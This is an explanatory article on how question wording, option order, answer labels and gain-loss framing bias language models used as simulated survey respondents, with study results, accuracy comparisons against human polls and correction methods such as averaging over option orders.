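# How scenario wording and question framing bias language models used as simulated subjects, and how researchers detect and reduce it

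## What are simulated subjects, and what counts as a wording bias?

A simulated subject is a language model whose answers stand in for those of a human participant in a survey or experiment. A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. The text a researcher gives it is the prompt. When the prompt describes a person and includes a survey question, the model returns the kind of answer such a person might give. A silicon sample is a set of simulated subjects, usually with varied descriptions, that replaces a sample of people.

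Academic researchers, polling companies and marketing firms are interested in the method largely because it is cheap. In *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, the machine learning researcher Ambuj Tewari notes that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars to put a ten-minute survey to 1,000 people. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, put the cost of 60,360 simulated sets of answers to 27 questions at about $600, or about $300 with a faster procedure. But a model's answers can change with prompt details that would make no difference to a person, and can stay the same where a person's would change.

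### The parts of a prompt

Most prompts for simulated subjects have four parts. The persona describes the person whom the model is to play, and the scenario sets out a situation. A question and a fixed list of answers follow. Here is an invented example:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Persona | You are a 58-year-old bus driver from Ohio. You have two grown children and vote in most elections. |
| Scenario | Your town plans to close its public library on Sundays to save money. |
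| Question | What do you think of this plan? |
| Answer options | Support / Neither support nor oppose / Oppose |

One answer to this prompt is of little use by itself, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and picks among them partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. The researcher therefore runs the prompt many times, often in fresh sessions so that earlier answers can't affect later ones, and then does the same with other personas, such as a retired nurse or a student. The shares of answers for each option make up the response distribution. Suppose it is 20% support, 30% neither and 50% oppose. To judge it, the researcher compares it with the answers of people who read the same question. Their answers might split 30%, 30% and 40%.

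Lam and colleagues used this method on a large scale. They gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, a persona for each of 2,012 people who had answered the World Values Survey in Singapore, and collected 30 simulated sets of answers per person. The simulated averages were moderately close to the real ones, but the simulated Singaporeans disagreed with one another less than the real respondents had.

### Silicon samples and *Homo silicus*

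Lisa Argyle and colleagues coined the term "silicon sampling" in 2023. They turned the demographic details of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, into short first-person backstories and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, continue each one. *AI-generated survey data*, a set of research notes on the field, gives the correlation between simulated and real vote choices as 0.90 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern. The method failed for political independents, and other researchers have since re-examined the result.

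In economics, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026; first released in 2023) proposes that a model can serve as *Homo silicus*, a counterpart to the perfectly rational *Homo economicus* of economic theory. A researcher gives the model preferences and information, places it in a scenario and observes what it chooses. In one scenario, taken from a 1986 survey by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% of the people in that survey judged the increase unfair or very unfair.

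Horton and colleagues put the scenario to GPT-4 with six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices, from $16 to $100, and collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations. Left-leaning personas always judged the $20 price unfair, while conservative and libertarian ones were more tolerant. Steeper increases generally drew harsher judgments. These patterns are plausible, but they can only be roughly compared with the 82% because Kahneman and colleagues recorded little about their respondents' politics. In about half of the combinations, however, all 100 answers were identical, which is hard to imagine among 100 real people of any political persuasion.

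### Three tasks that look alike

A researcher can use nearly the same words to set a model three different tasks: answer as itself, answer as a persona, or predict how a certain kind of person would answer. Horton and colleagues distinguish studying a model's own behavior from their goal of learning about humans, but many prompts mix these tasks.

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of human respondents, has published the prompt it used for one of its silicon samples. The company first asks the model to role-play, telling it to "act as a substitute for a human respondent". It then asks the model for a prediction, requesting an answer "in the way you think the given persona would answer" and finally the response "that you think is most likely".

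The mixture matters because a model that performs perfectly would answer differently in each case. Suppose 60% of people similar to the bus driver oppose the library plan. A model that plays the part well should answer "oppose" in about 60 of 100 runs, while a model that correctly names the most likely answer will say "oppose" in all 100. A researcher who reads those 100 answers as a response distribution will wrongly conclude that all such people oppose the plan.

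Wording should also affect each kind of answer differently. A persona's answers should change when rewording the question would change the answers of the person it represents. A prediction should depend on the question the person would be asked, but not on how the request for a prediction is worded. When a model answers as itself, no human answer can serve as the standard, so researchers can only check whether its answers agree across phrasings that mean the same thing.

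The target can also be a group or an individual, and *Synthetic respondents*, from the same research notes, distinguishes the two. A group simulation only has to get the overall response distribution right. A "digital twin" is a model of one specific person, which a researcher builds from that person's survey history or demographic details. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a group average, so success with groups is weak evidence of success with twins.

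### When is sensitivity to wording a fault?

People are also sensitive to wording. The order of questions in a survey affects their answers, and survey researchers have spent decades on ways to control for it. People choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are presented as gains or losses. In an experiment by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, participants divided a federal budget between highway safety and car safety, and they favored whichever division the researchers presented as the status quo. A simulated subject that ignored question order and framing would be a poor substitute for a person because it would be more consistent than people are.

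The right standard is therefore the human change, and not zero change. If a researcher writes two versions of a question and puts both to people and to a model, each side yields a shift: the share who choose an answer under version 2 minus the share under version 1. A wording bias is a gap between the model's shift and the human one. It takes three forms, with invented shares of "oppose" answers:

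| Error | People, version 1 to 2 | Model, version 1 to 2 | Human shift | Model shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False shift: the model moves where people do not | 40% to 41% | 40% to 58% | +1 | +18 |
| Missed shift: the model stays still where people move | 40% to 55% | 48% to 48% | +15 | 0 |
| Wrong-sized shift: both move, by different amounts | 40% to 50% | 40% to 75% | +10 | +35 |

The one-point human shift in the top row counts as no movement because, with 1,000 people per version, chance would typically produce a difference of about two points. A wrong-sized shift can also be smaller than the human one or go in the opposite direction.

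The missed shift is easy to overlook if a researcher checks only the average. Averaged over the two versions, the people in that row oppose the plan 47.5% of the time and the model 48%, so the simulation would seem excellent. Yet a study comparing the versions would find no difference in the model's answers, while people's answers differ by 15 points. A model can also be ten points too high on both versions and still get the shift exactly right.

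Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) changed only the order of the facts that models were given about each respondent, keeping the wording the same. Overall estimates of public opinion moved by ten points or more in some cases. Human respondents don't read descriptions of themselves before answering, so there is no human order effect for the models to reproduce, and the whole shift is error. In the budget scenario, Horton and colleagues found that some models strongly favored whichever option was labeled the status quo, while others barely reacted to the label. People do react to it, so the models that barely reacted miss a human effect. Judging whether the strong reactions are the right size requires human data.

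### Measuring the distance from human answers

Three measures of the gap between simulated and human answers recur in this field. The library example shows how they differ. Take the model from before as Model A, and add a Model B whose surplus answers fall on the middle option:

| | Support | Neither | Oppose | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
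| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | – | – | – |
| Model A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 6.7 points | 0.20 steps | 0.011 |
| Model B | 20% | 40% | 40% | 6.7 points | 0.10 steps | 0.012 |

The simplest measure is mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the estimates and the true figures, regardless of direction. Model A is off by 10, 0 and 10 points on the three options, so its mean absolute error is 6.7 points. Researchers also average over many questions instead of over the options of one. Pew Research Center (2023) used mean absolute error to compare online samples of real people.

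The Wasserstein distance takes the order of the options into account. It is the least work needed to turn one response distribution into the other, where work means the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move. To match the people, 10% of Model A's answers must move two steps, from "oppose" to "support", so the distance is 0.10 × 2 = 0.20. For Model B, 10% of the answers must move one step, from "neither" to "support", so the distance is 0.10. The measure suits scales that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", where an answer one step off is a smaller mistake than one four steps off.

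The Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores order, and so suits options that have none, such as a list of parties. It compares each response distribution with the midpoint between them. For Model A and the people the midpoint is 25%, 30% and 45%. For each side, multiply every option's share by the base-2 logarithm of that share divided by the midpoint share, and add up the results:

- Model A: 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.25) + 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.30) + 0.50 × log₂(0.50/0.45) = 0.0116
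- People: 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.25) + 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.30) + 0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.45) = 0.0109

The average of the two is 0.011. Identical distributions score 0, and distributions with no option in common score 1. Model B scores slightly worse than Model A because its extra ten points are on a less popular option, where they make a bigger proportional difference. Some papers report the square root of this number, about 0.11 here, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses.

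None of these measures shows which way answers shift. If rewording a question moves people ten points toward "oppose" and a model ten points toward "support", the distance between versions can be the same for both. Studies of wording bias therefore also need the signed shift.

### How accurate are simulated respondents now?

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organization, published a large test of synthetic surveys, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026). Smith and colleagues built digital twins from people's profile information, asked them survey questions and compared the results with high-quality opinion polls. They separately examined topical questions, factual knowledge and expressions of certainty, and the effect of changing the AI model. They concluded that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially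 large errors for Republicans and for Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers 19 studies with 164 outcomes, and the twins' answers correlated with human answers at only 0.20 on average. Stereotyping is one of the five distortions it describes. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports a test of a system of simulated respondents called THESEUS, which had an overall error of 6.6 percentage points. The error was much larger within parties, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, which suggests that most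 of it was not random noise, since more runs would have reduced that.

Verasight has a commercial interest in the failure of its synthetic competitors, but its figures agree with Pew's general conclusion. The two disagree on the direction of the group errors. Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups, whereas THESEUS pulled every party toward an even split. The systems differ, so both findings may well be right. If they are, no single adjustment for "AI bias" will work, because a correction that helped one system would make the other worse.

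Accuracy also varies by topic. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic data with actual results in 14 Senate races. The synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, and same-day polling averages missed it by 6.4. (Both figures are root mean square errors, which give large misses extra weight.) The gap was not wide, but Senate races are heavily polled, and simulated respondents have the most to go on for questions of that kind.

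## Which changes to a survey question move a model's answers?

A model's answers can shift when a researcher reorders or relabels the options, leaves out "don't know", asks for agreement with a statement, paraphrases the question or misspells words in it. Survey researchers have recorded how most of these changes affect people's answers. Models often fail to reproduce those effects, and they fail in different ways. For option order, studies have even found shifts in opposite directions.

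Most of the tests pair a real survey question with a second version that differs in one respect. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) built 2,578 such pairs from Pew's American Trends Panel, a recurring US survey. They collected 50 answers per version from nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. Some pairs tested changes that shift people's answers in survey experiments, while others added only typos or scrambled letters, which people read without trouble. No model's answers shifted as people's do on all five kinds of meaningful change, and every model's answers shifted on some of the harmless ones by more than chance would explain. The team relied on older research for the human results instead of testing its own pairs on people, so it could compare the direction of the shifts but not their size.

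A year later, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, ran a similar test on nine newer models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They changed 62 questions from the World Values Survey in ten ways and asked every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. Neither team gave its models personas, which might make answers more or less steady.

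### Option order

Suppose a survey asks how important having children is for a woman's fulfillment, with options running from "essential" to "not important". Reversing the list can change people's answers even though the question stays the same. *GYROval* (2026) notes in its overview of the field that people who read a list tend to favor the first options, while people who hear it tend to favor the last ones. One explanation is that many respondents settle for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one.

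All nine models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested chose the same answer more often when it came last in the list than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5% to over 2,000%, and was largest for Llama 3.1 8B. People tend to favor the start of the list in a written questionnaire and the end on the telephone, so the models' bias is closer to that of telephone respondents.

Other studies found different effects of option order. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models long lists of options with one correct answer and found that models increasingly chose early options as the lists grew, even when the options were numbered in reverse. Tjuatja and colleagues compared three Llama 2 base models, which had only learned to continue text, with the chat versions that Meta had trained further on human ratings. Reversing the options shifted the answers of all three base models in one direction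 and those of two chat versions in the other, while the third chat version's answers hardly shifted.

The direction of an order effect can even change within one model. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of whether models give in to users' opinions, found mostly small order effects, except in GPT-5 mini. When that model restated its verdict in open text, it leaned toward the first-listed option by 15.8 points. It leaned toward the last-listed option by 23.3 points in a yes/no format and by 12.9 in a forced choice. Researchers therefore can't simply apply a correction from another study and have to measure the effect for the model, answer format and list length they are using.

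The order of the options still affects some newer models. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), models chose which of two qualities a future update should improve. Swapping the order of the two qualities reversed the winner in 46% of the clear-cut pairs for Claude Sonnet 5 and in 19% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

The order of answer options can also distort a comparison between groups, which is often the purpose of a study. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) simulated older and younger Europeans and, as a side check, reversed the answer options. For one model, the gap between the age groups went from 0.5 to -1.667, so the other group appeared lonelier. For two other models, the gap moved by about a third of a point but kept its sign. The check was small, and the study presents it as a diagnostic, not as an estimate of how large such effects usually are. Still, the position effect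 differed between the age groups, since an equal effect in both would have canceled out of the gap.

### Option labels

Researchers usually put a letter in front of each option so that the model can reply with a single character. Human surveys are known to have order effects, in which an option's place in the list affects how often people choose it. Models can also favor an option because of its letter.

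Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested whether 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, favor the answer labeled A. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly survey of households, and recorded how often each model picked A when the answers were shuffled across the letters. On a two-option question, a model that picks A half the time has an "A-bias" of 0, and one that always picks A has an A-bias of 0.5. All the models had a substantial A-bias, which persisted when the letter A was moved to other positions in the list. In some models, the bias was large enough to change the makeup of the simulated population. For example, reversing the options on the question about a person's sex switched GPT-2's simulated population between mostly male and mostly female.

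A model's preference for one answer letter can also look like a reaction to wording. People respond differently to "not allow" and "forbid", though the two mean the same thing. When Tjuatja and colleagues tested this, their three Llama 2 base models shifted by 42 to 60 points in the opposite direction from people. But the calculation compares "B" answers to one version with "A" answers to the other. A model that favored "A" regardless of the verb would produce the same result, so the shifts may have little to do with the word "forbid".

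Label effects were much smaller in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), which kept the option texts in place and swapped only their letters. The chosen text changed in 0.0% to 8.7% of items across five models. Labels that carry meaning had a larger effect. Laya, the most sensitive model, gave the same answer under every labeling in 91.3% of items with letter labels, but in only 77.8% when the labels were words such as "poor" and "rich". Plain letters or numbers are therefore safer, though they can still affect answers.

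### A missing "don't know"

Some people have no idea how many of their neighbors share their politics. If a survey question gives them a scale from "all of them" to "none of them" with no "don't know" option, many of these people choose "about half". If the scale includes "don't know", some of them choose that instead, so fewer choose "about half".

When Tjuatja and colleagues added a "don't know" option, five of their nine models chose the middle option less often, as people do, but only by 1.6 to 4.3 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it 11.9 points more often. Rupprecht and colleagues instead removed the "don't know" option, and none of their models consistently behaved like people.

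A person who picks "don't know" usually lacks an opinion, but a model that picks it may be avoiding the topic. Even with the original wording, Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions about elections with "don't know" or an invalid reply in 91.3% of interviews. In Tjuatja and colleagues' early trials, GPT-4 gave no valid answer in 50 attempts to nearly a quarter of the questions, so the team left it out of the study. Removing "don't know" in such cases may make avoidance look like an opinion. Rupprecht and colleagues suggest that researchers consider keeping the option, partly because it shows which topics a model is restricted on.

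Adding a middle option also affects answers. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) report that six of the same nine models chose the middle of a five-point scale significantly more often than they would if their answers were evenly spread, and eight did so on an eleven-point scale. People also tend to favor the middle, but this result doesn't prove that the models are biased, because the middle may be the most common honest answer to some questions.

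### Agree-disagree phrasing

People tend to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. This is called acquiescence bias, and one estimate of its size is around 10%. Survey designers therefore prefer to ask "Is the country more united or more divided?" rather than "Do you agree that the country is more united?"

Six of Tjuatja and colleagues' nine models also moved toward agreement, by 2 to 19 points, when a neutral question was reworded to begin with "Wouldn't you agree". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected that a "yes" to a negative question like this can be ambiguous. Braun tested five models on about 38,000 question variants in English, German and Polish, all based on legal texts. One item asks whether a contract clause is valid or void. Its variants ask whether the clause is valid, whether the model agrees that it is valid, and whether the model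 disagrees that it is valid.

In English, replacing the choice between "valid" and "void" with a yes/no question raised the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%. When the question asked about disagreement, so that "no" meant the clause was valid, "no" still became more common in four of the five models. Braun concluded that the models lean toward the word "no" whatever it implies. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

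Another check on Braun's counts suggests the opposite. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so the two shares of "yes" over the 3,394 English items should add up to 100%. A total above 100% means a model said "yes" to both questions more often than it said "no" to both.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Total |
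|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

(The totals add the unrounded shares.)

By this measure four of the five models lean toward "yes", as people do, and GPT-4o is nearly balanced. The two results differ because Braun used the neutral question as the baseline. The option that later became "yes" always came first in that question, and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 86% of the time. If it did so partly because that option came first, the later rise in "no" may partly come from losing that advantage. The table isn't conclusive either, since models may misread the double negative in "disagree that this clause is valid".

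*RBCorr* (2026) provides independent support for a lean toward "no", finding a moderate one in every model it tested on yes/no datasets. Like Braun's items, however, those questions have right answers, and a habit of saying "no" to factual questions may not carry over to opinions. The safest reading is that the yes/no format moves models' answers, but the direction depends on the comparison. Researchers who need the format can ask each question in both its original and reversed form. This also helps separate acquiescence, a pull toward the word "yes", from social desirability bias, a pull toward approved opinions.

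### Paraphrases and typing errors

Typos change models' answers to survey questions, even though people understand "Could you zell me whether you trust people from this froup" without difficulty and shouldn't answer it differently. On the questions that Tjuatja and colleagues used to test agreement, the leading wording moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by 5.5 points, while scrambling the inner letters of each word moved them by 28.7. A researcher who saw only the first number might take it for a human-like effect, although the model reacted five times as strongly to a change that people would barely notice. The chat versions of Llama 2 were generally more sensitive to such noise than the base models, so training a model to be a helpful assistant doesn't necessarily make its answers steadier.

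Rupprecht and colleagues counted the questions on which a change made no difference at all, meaning that the 25 answers to each version split in exactly the same way. Kreutner and colleagues list the shares for each model:

| Change to the question | Unaffected questions, average of nine models | Unaffected questions, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Options reversed | 37% | 50% |
| "Don't know" removed | 54% | 73% |
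| Middle option added or removed | 40% | 60% |
| Letters replaced at random | 41% | 52% |
| Letters swapped within a word | 50% | 76% |
| Letters replaced by neighboring keys | 40% | 58% |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 50% | 58% |
| Whole question paraphrased | 36% | 66% |

On average, paraphrasing the question and reversing the options changed the models' answers most, and combining the two changed them more than either did alone. Larger models' answers generally changed less. Reversing the options affected the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, on every question.

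However, these figures overstate how fragile the models are. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, two batches of 25 answers to the *same* wording will split identically only about one time in seven. The smaller models' answers varied more from run to run, so some of their apparent sensitivity to wording is randomness. Researchers could measure this randomness by comparing two batches of answers to the original question.

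A paraphrase may change a question's meaning, so a shift in the model's answers is harder to interpret than a shift after a typo, which is almost certainly error. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the paraphrases, and the team checked them by hand but acknowledges that some meanings may have shifted slightly. People might also have answered some of the paraphrases differently, so a shift in the model's answers is only a possible error until people have answered both versions.

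### How the answer is collected

So far the changes have all been to the question. The way in which a researcher extracts an answer from the model matters too, and there are three main ways to do it:

- **Token probabilities.** The researcher reads off the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B" and so on as its first token (a word or a piece of one) and treats them as the response distribution.
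- **Forced choice.** The model has to write one of the listed options and nothing else. Software can block all other output.
- **Free text coded later.** The model answers in its own words, and then a person or a model assigns the answer to an option.

Token probabilities give a whole distribution from a single run. But if a chat model starts its reply with "My answer is B", the first token is "My", and the small probabilities left for the letters may not match the answer that follows. A variant of forced choice avoids this problem by asking the model to state a percentage for every option. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that stated percentages and token probabilities can disagree even on which answer is most likely for a given group.

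*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of collecting models' answers to the same survey questions. The researchers gave ten open-weight models personas based on real respondents to four US and German surveys, asked them to predict those people's votes and political attitudes, and collected 32 million answers. Each question came in four versions, with the options in original or reverse order and with or without letters. The researchers measured how closely a model's answers about the same person agreed across versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Models with 32 to 70 billion parameters scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 with forced choice and 0.76 with coded free text. The smallest models scored no higher than 0.34 with any method.

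Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues read token probabilities, which turned out to be among the methods most sensitive to order and labels, so models that write out their answers may favor the letter A less than that study suggests. But Rupprecht and colleagues used written forced choices and still found a preference for the last option.

The methods that gave steadier answers across versions mostly gave more accurate ones too. Forced choice matched individuals best on most of the surveys. Stated percentages matched the response distributions of groups best on three surveys and were close to best on the fourth. Letting the model reason first did not consistently improve results. Ahnert and colleagues advise against token probabilities for simulated surveys and recommend trying forced choice or stated percentages first. They also warn that perfect agreement may be undesirable, because a short persona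 leaves much about a person open and a model that gives the same answer every time may only be repeating a stereotype.

A model's answers also depend on whether questions are asked together or separately. Kreutner and colleagues simulated 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies, who had rated their warmth toward 16 social groups from 0 to 100. With Llama 3.3 70B, asking all 16 questions in one prompt reduced the distance between the simulated and human distributions by about 8% compared with asking each in a fresh session, and took less than half the computing time. With the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the single prompt made the match worse.

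### Averaging over option orders

The standard remedy for order effects, taken from human surveys, is to show the options in different orders and average the results. *GYROval* describes this as the only workable remedy for models that researchers reach over the internet and that return only text. Telling a model that the options are in random order doesn't remove the bias, and neither does asking it to reason step by step.

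Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues illustrate the method with a census question on whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. The model puts some probability on tokens other than A and B, so the shares below are rescaled to add up to 100%:

| Order of options | Probability of A | Probability of B | Share for "yes" | Share for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Yes, B. No | 0.82 | 0.11 | 88% | 12% |
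| A. No, B. Yes | 0.80 | 0.15 | 16% | 84% |
| Average | | | 52% | 48% |

Suppose that the model would say "yes" in a share *y* of cases if order had no effect, and that being option A adds *b* points to an answer. Then *y* + *b* = 88 and *y* − *b* = 16, which gives *y* = 52 and *b* = 36. In the average, the 36 points are added once and subtracted once, so they disappear. (The option marked A is also the first on the list, so this calculation can't separate the effect of the letter from that of the position.)

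The position effect is gone, but the answer is still badly wrong. Most people have not given birth in the past year, yet the corrected model splits almost evenly between yes and no. After averaging, the base models gave nearly even splits on every question in the study, whatever the census figures were. Models with further training varied more between questions but did not generally get closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

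Answers this flat can also mislead because they seem to "represent" whichever group is most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found that base models best reflected the views of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these are the groups whose answers were closest to an even split.

The prompts contained no persona and didn't say who "this person" was, so it isn't obvious that a model should respond with national statistics. A silicon sample with detailed personas gives the model more information. But anything that makes those answers more human-like will have to come from the personas or the model, since averaging adds no information about people.

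The arithmetic also works only if the position effect is a fixed number of points. If a model always picks A, the two orders give 100% and 0%, so the average is 50% for any question and carries no information about what the model would otherwise have answered. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) estimated models' preferences for particular letters and removed them mathematically. This reduced the overall tilt toward those letters, but individual answers still flipped with the order about as often as before. A balanced total can therefore hide simulated people whose answers change with the order of the options, which is a serious problem if the researcher wants to know who holds which opinion.

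Reversing the list is not enough to cancel position bias when a question has more than two options. The middle option of "support, neither, oppose" stays in the middle, so any bias toward that position remains. A list of parties can be shown in every possible order, but even five parties have 120 orders. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues capped the number of orders at 5,000 for long lists, and at 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. An opinion scale has only two natural orders, and moving its middle option would make the scale look strange.

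QSTN, a free toolkit described by Kreutner and colleagues, automates much of this work. It can reverse or shuffle options and questions, change labels, remove "don't know", add typos and paraphrases, and switch between collection methods, and researchers can use it with or without programming. If everyone in a human survey read the options in one fixed order, their answers contain an order effect too, and averaging the model's answers over different orders doesn't remove it. Comparing those averages with human answers is fair when people also saw the options in varying orders. If people saw only one order, researchers should give the model that order and use its averaged answers to check how much the order matters.

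## Do gains, losses and nudges affect simulated subjects as they affect people?

Gain and loss wording, default options and cover stories usually shift models' answers in the same direction as people's, but often by the wrong amount. The effect ranges from very small in some models to several times the human effect in others.

### The disease problem

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Some participants read about lives saved and others about deaths:

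| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people are saved | 1-in-3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2-in-3 chance that nobody is |
| Loss | 400 people die | 1-in-3 chance that nobody dies, 2-in-3 chance that all 600 die |

Both rows describe the same outcomes. Saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die, and "nobody dies" means all 600 live. The gamble saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people on average, as many as the sure option. Yet *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 72% of people chose the sure option under the gain wording and only 22% under the loss wording. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.

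### Gain and loss wording in six models

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested six models on a version of this problem and three others like it, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, the safe option kept a third of what was at risk. Every scenario had a mirrored version with the opposite wording, and the four originals also had two paraphrases each. In some runs the models could first open up to two, three or four of seven cards with details such as cost, timing and the worst case. The study collected 11,519 choices. These are the results without the paraphrases:

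| Model | Safe choices, gain wording, no cards | Safe choices, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, up to 2 cards | Gap, up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |

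(Gaps are in percentage points and come from unrounded shares.)

Without cards, every model shifted in the same direction as people, by 27 to 79 points. The 50-point shift Tversky and Kahneman found is in the middle of that range, but four of the models almost never gambled under the gain wording, whereas 28% of the people in 1981 did. The size of the shift also varied between the original wording and its paraphrases, by 7 points in the steadiest model and 50 in the least steady. A researcher who tests only one wording could therefore badly misjudge how sensitive a model is to framing.

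The gaps may have been smaller with cards because most of the cards counted against the gamble, rather than because information makes models less sensitive to wording. In the outbreak scenario, for example, the gamble's effect was delayed by two weeks and its side effects were unknown. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time under the gain wording, so a push toward safety could only make that choice more common under the loss wording, which alone would narrow the gap. The cards also restated the outcomes, some as gains and some as losses, and the prompt changed from one step to two. In GPT-4o mini, the gap was larger with four cards than with none.

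Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students. After opening at most one card, students chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording, a gap of 19 points before rounding. That is smaller than any model's gap without cards, but the comparison is weak because topic or fatigue could account for some or all of the students' gap. The outbreak and the fund always came first and always as gains, while the storm and the wildfire came last and always as losses. After opening more cards, students showed no clear gap. This doesn't show that information protects people from framing, because students chose how many cards to open and read the same cards that favored the safe option.

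None of the six models had a persona. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) comes closer to a real silicon sample and compares its results with human ones. It showed 400 simulated respondents each of four news-style messages from an earlier experiment on people, about crime, terrorism, health care and economic stimulus. These messages present an issue in a certain light instead of restating an outcome as a gain or loss. In people, a message shifted opinion on its own topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely answers vary). With demographic personas, the shift was 0.64 for a Qwen model and 0.45 for a Gemma model. Qwen's effects across messages and topics correlated closely with the human ones, at 0.85. A campaign could thus use Qwen to get a fair idea of which messages work best, but would overestimate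 their effects about sixfold. The paper's own method of building personas reduced the effects, but they remained several times too large.

### Reasoning and conversational models

Chandramouli and Gernand's models answered directly. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, may behave differently. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between pairs of gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly chose the option that paid more on average. Changing the order of the options, or switching between the gain and loss versions, made little difference to how well they did this, but both changes affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference between the two groups.

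However, unlike the disease problem, this test changed the outcomes in the loss version. One pair offered an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500, and in the loss version participants stood to lose those amounts. The gamble wins or loses 4,000 on average, so someone who maximizes the average payoff should take it as a gain and refuse it as a loss. The study's consistency measure therefore gives switching a perfect score. But prospect theory predicts that people will switch in the opposite direction, taking the sure gain and then gambling to avoid the sure loss, which also gets a perfect score. This may be why people seemed less sensitive to framing than conversational models in this study.

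The two options in the disease problem have the same average outcome, so calculating it gives no reason to prefer either. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, restated risky scenarios of this kind as pure mathematics. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 then judged the options equivalent in every run, for both gains and losses. The framing effects Payne had found with verbal scenarios disappeared.

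Framing can also change the advice that reasoning models give in words. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about medical, financial, career and legal decisions, giving either the chance of success or the matching chance of failure. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues count as a reasoning model, each changed their recommendation in about a third of cases.

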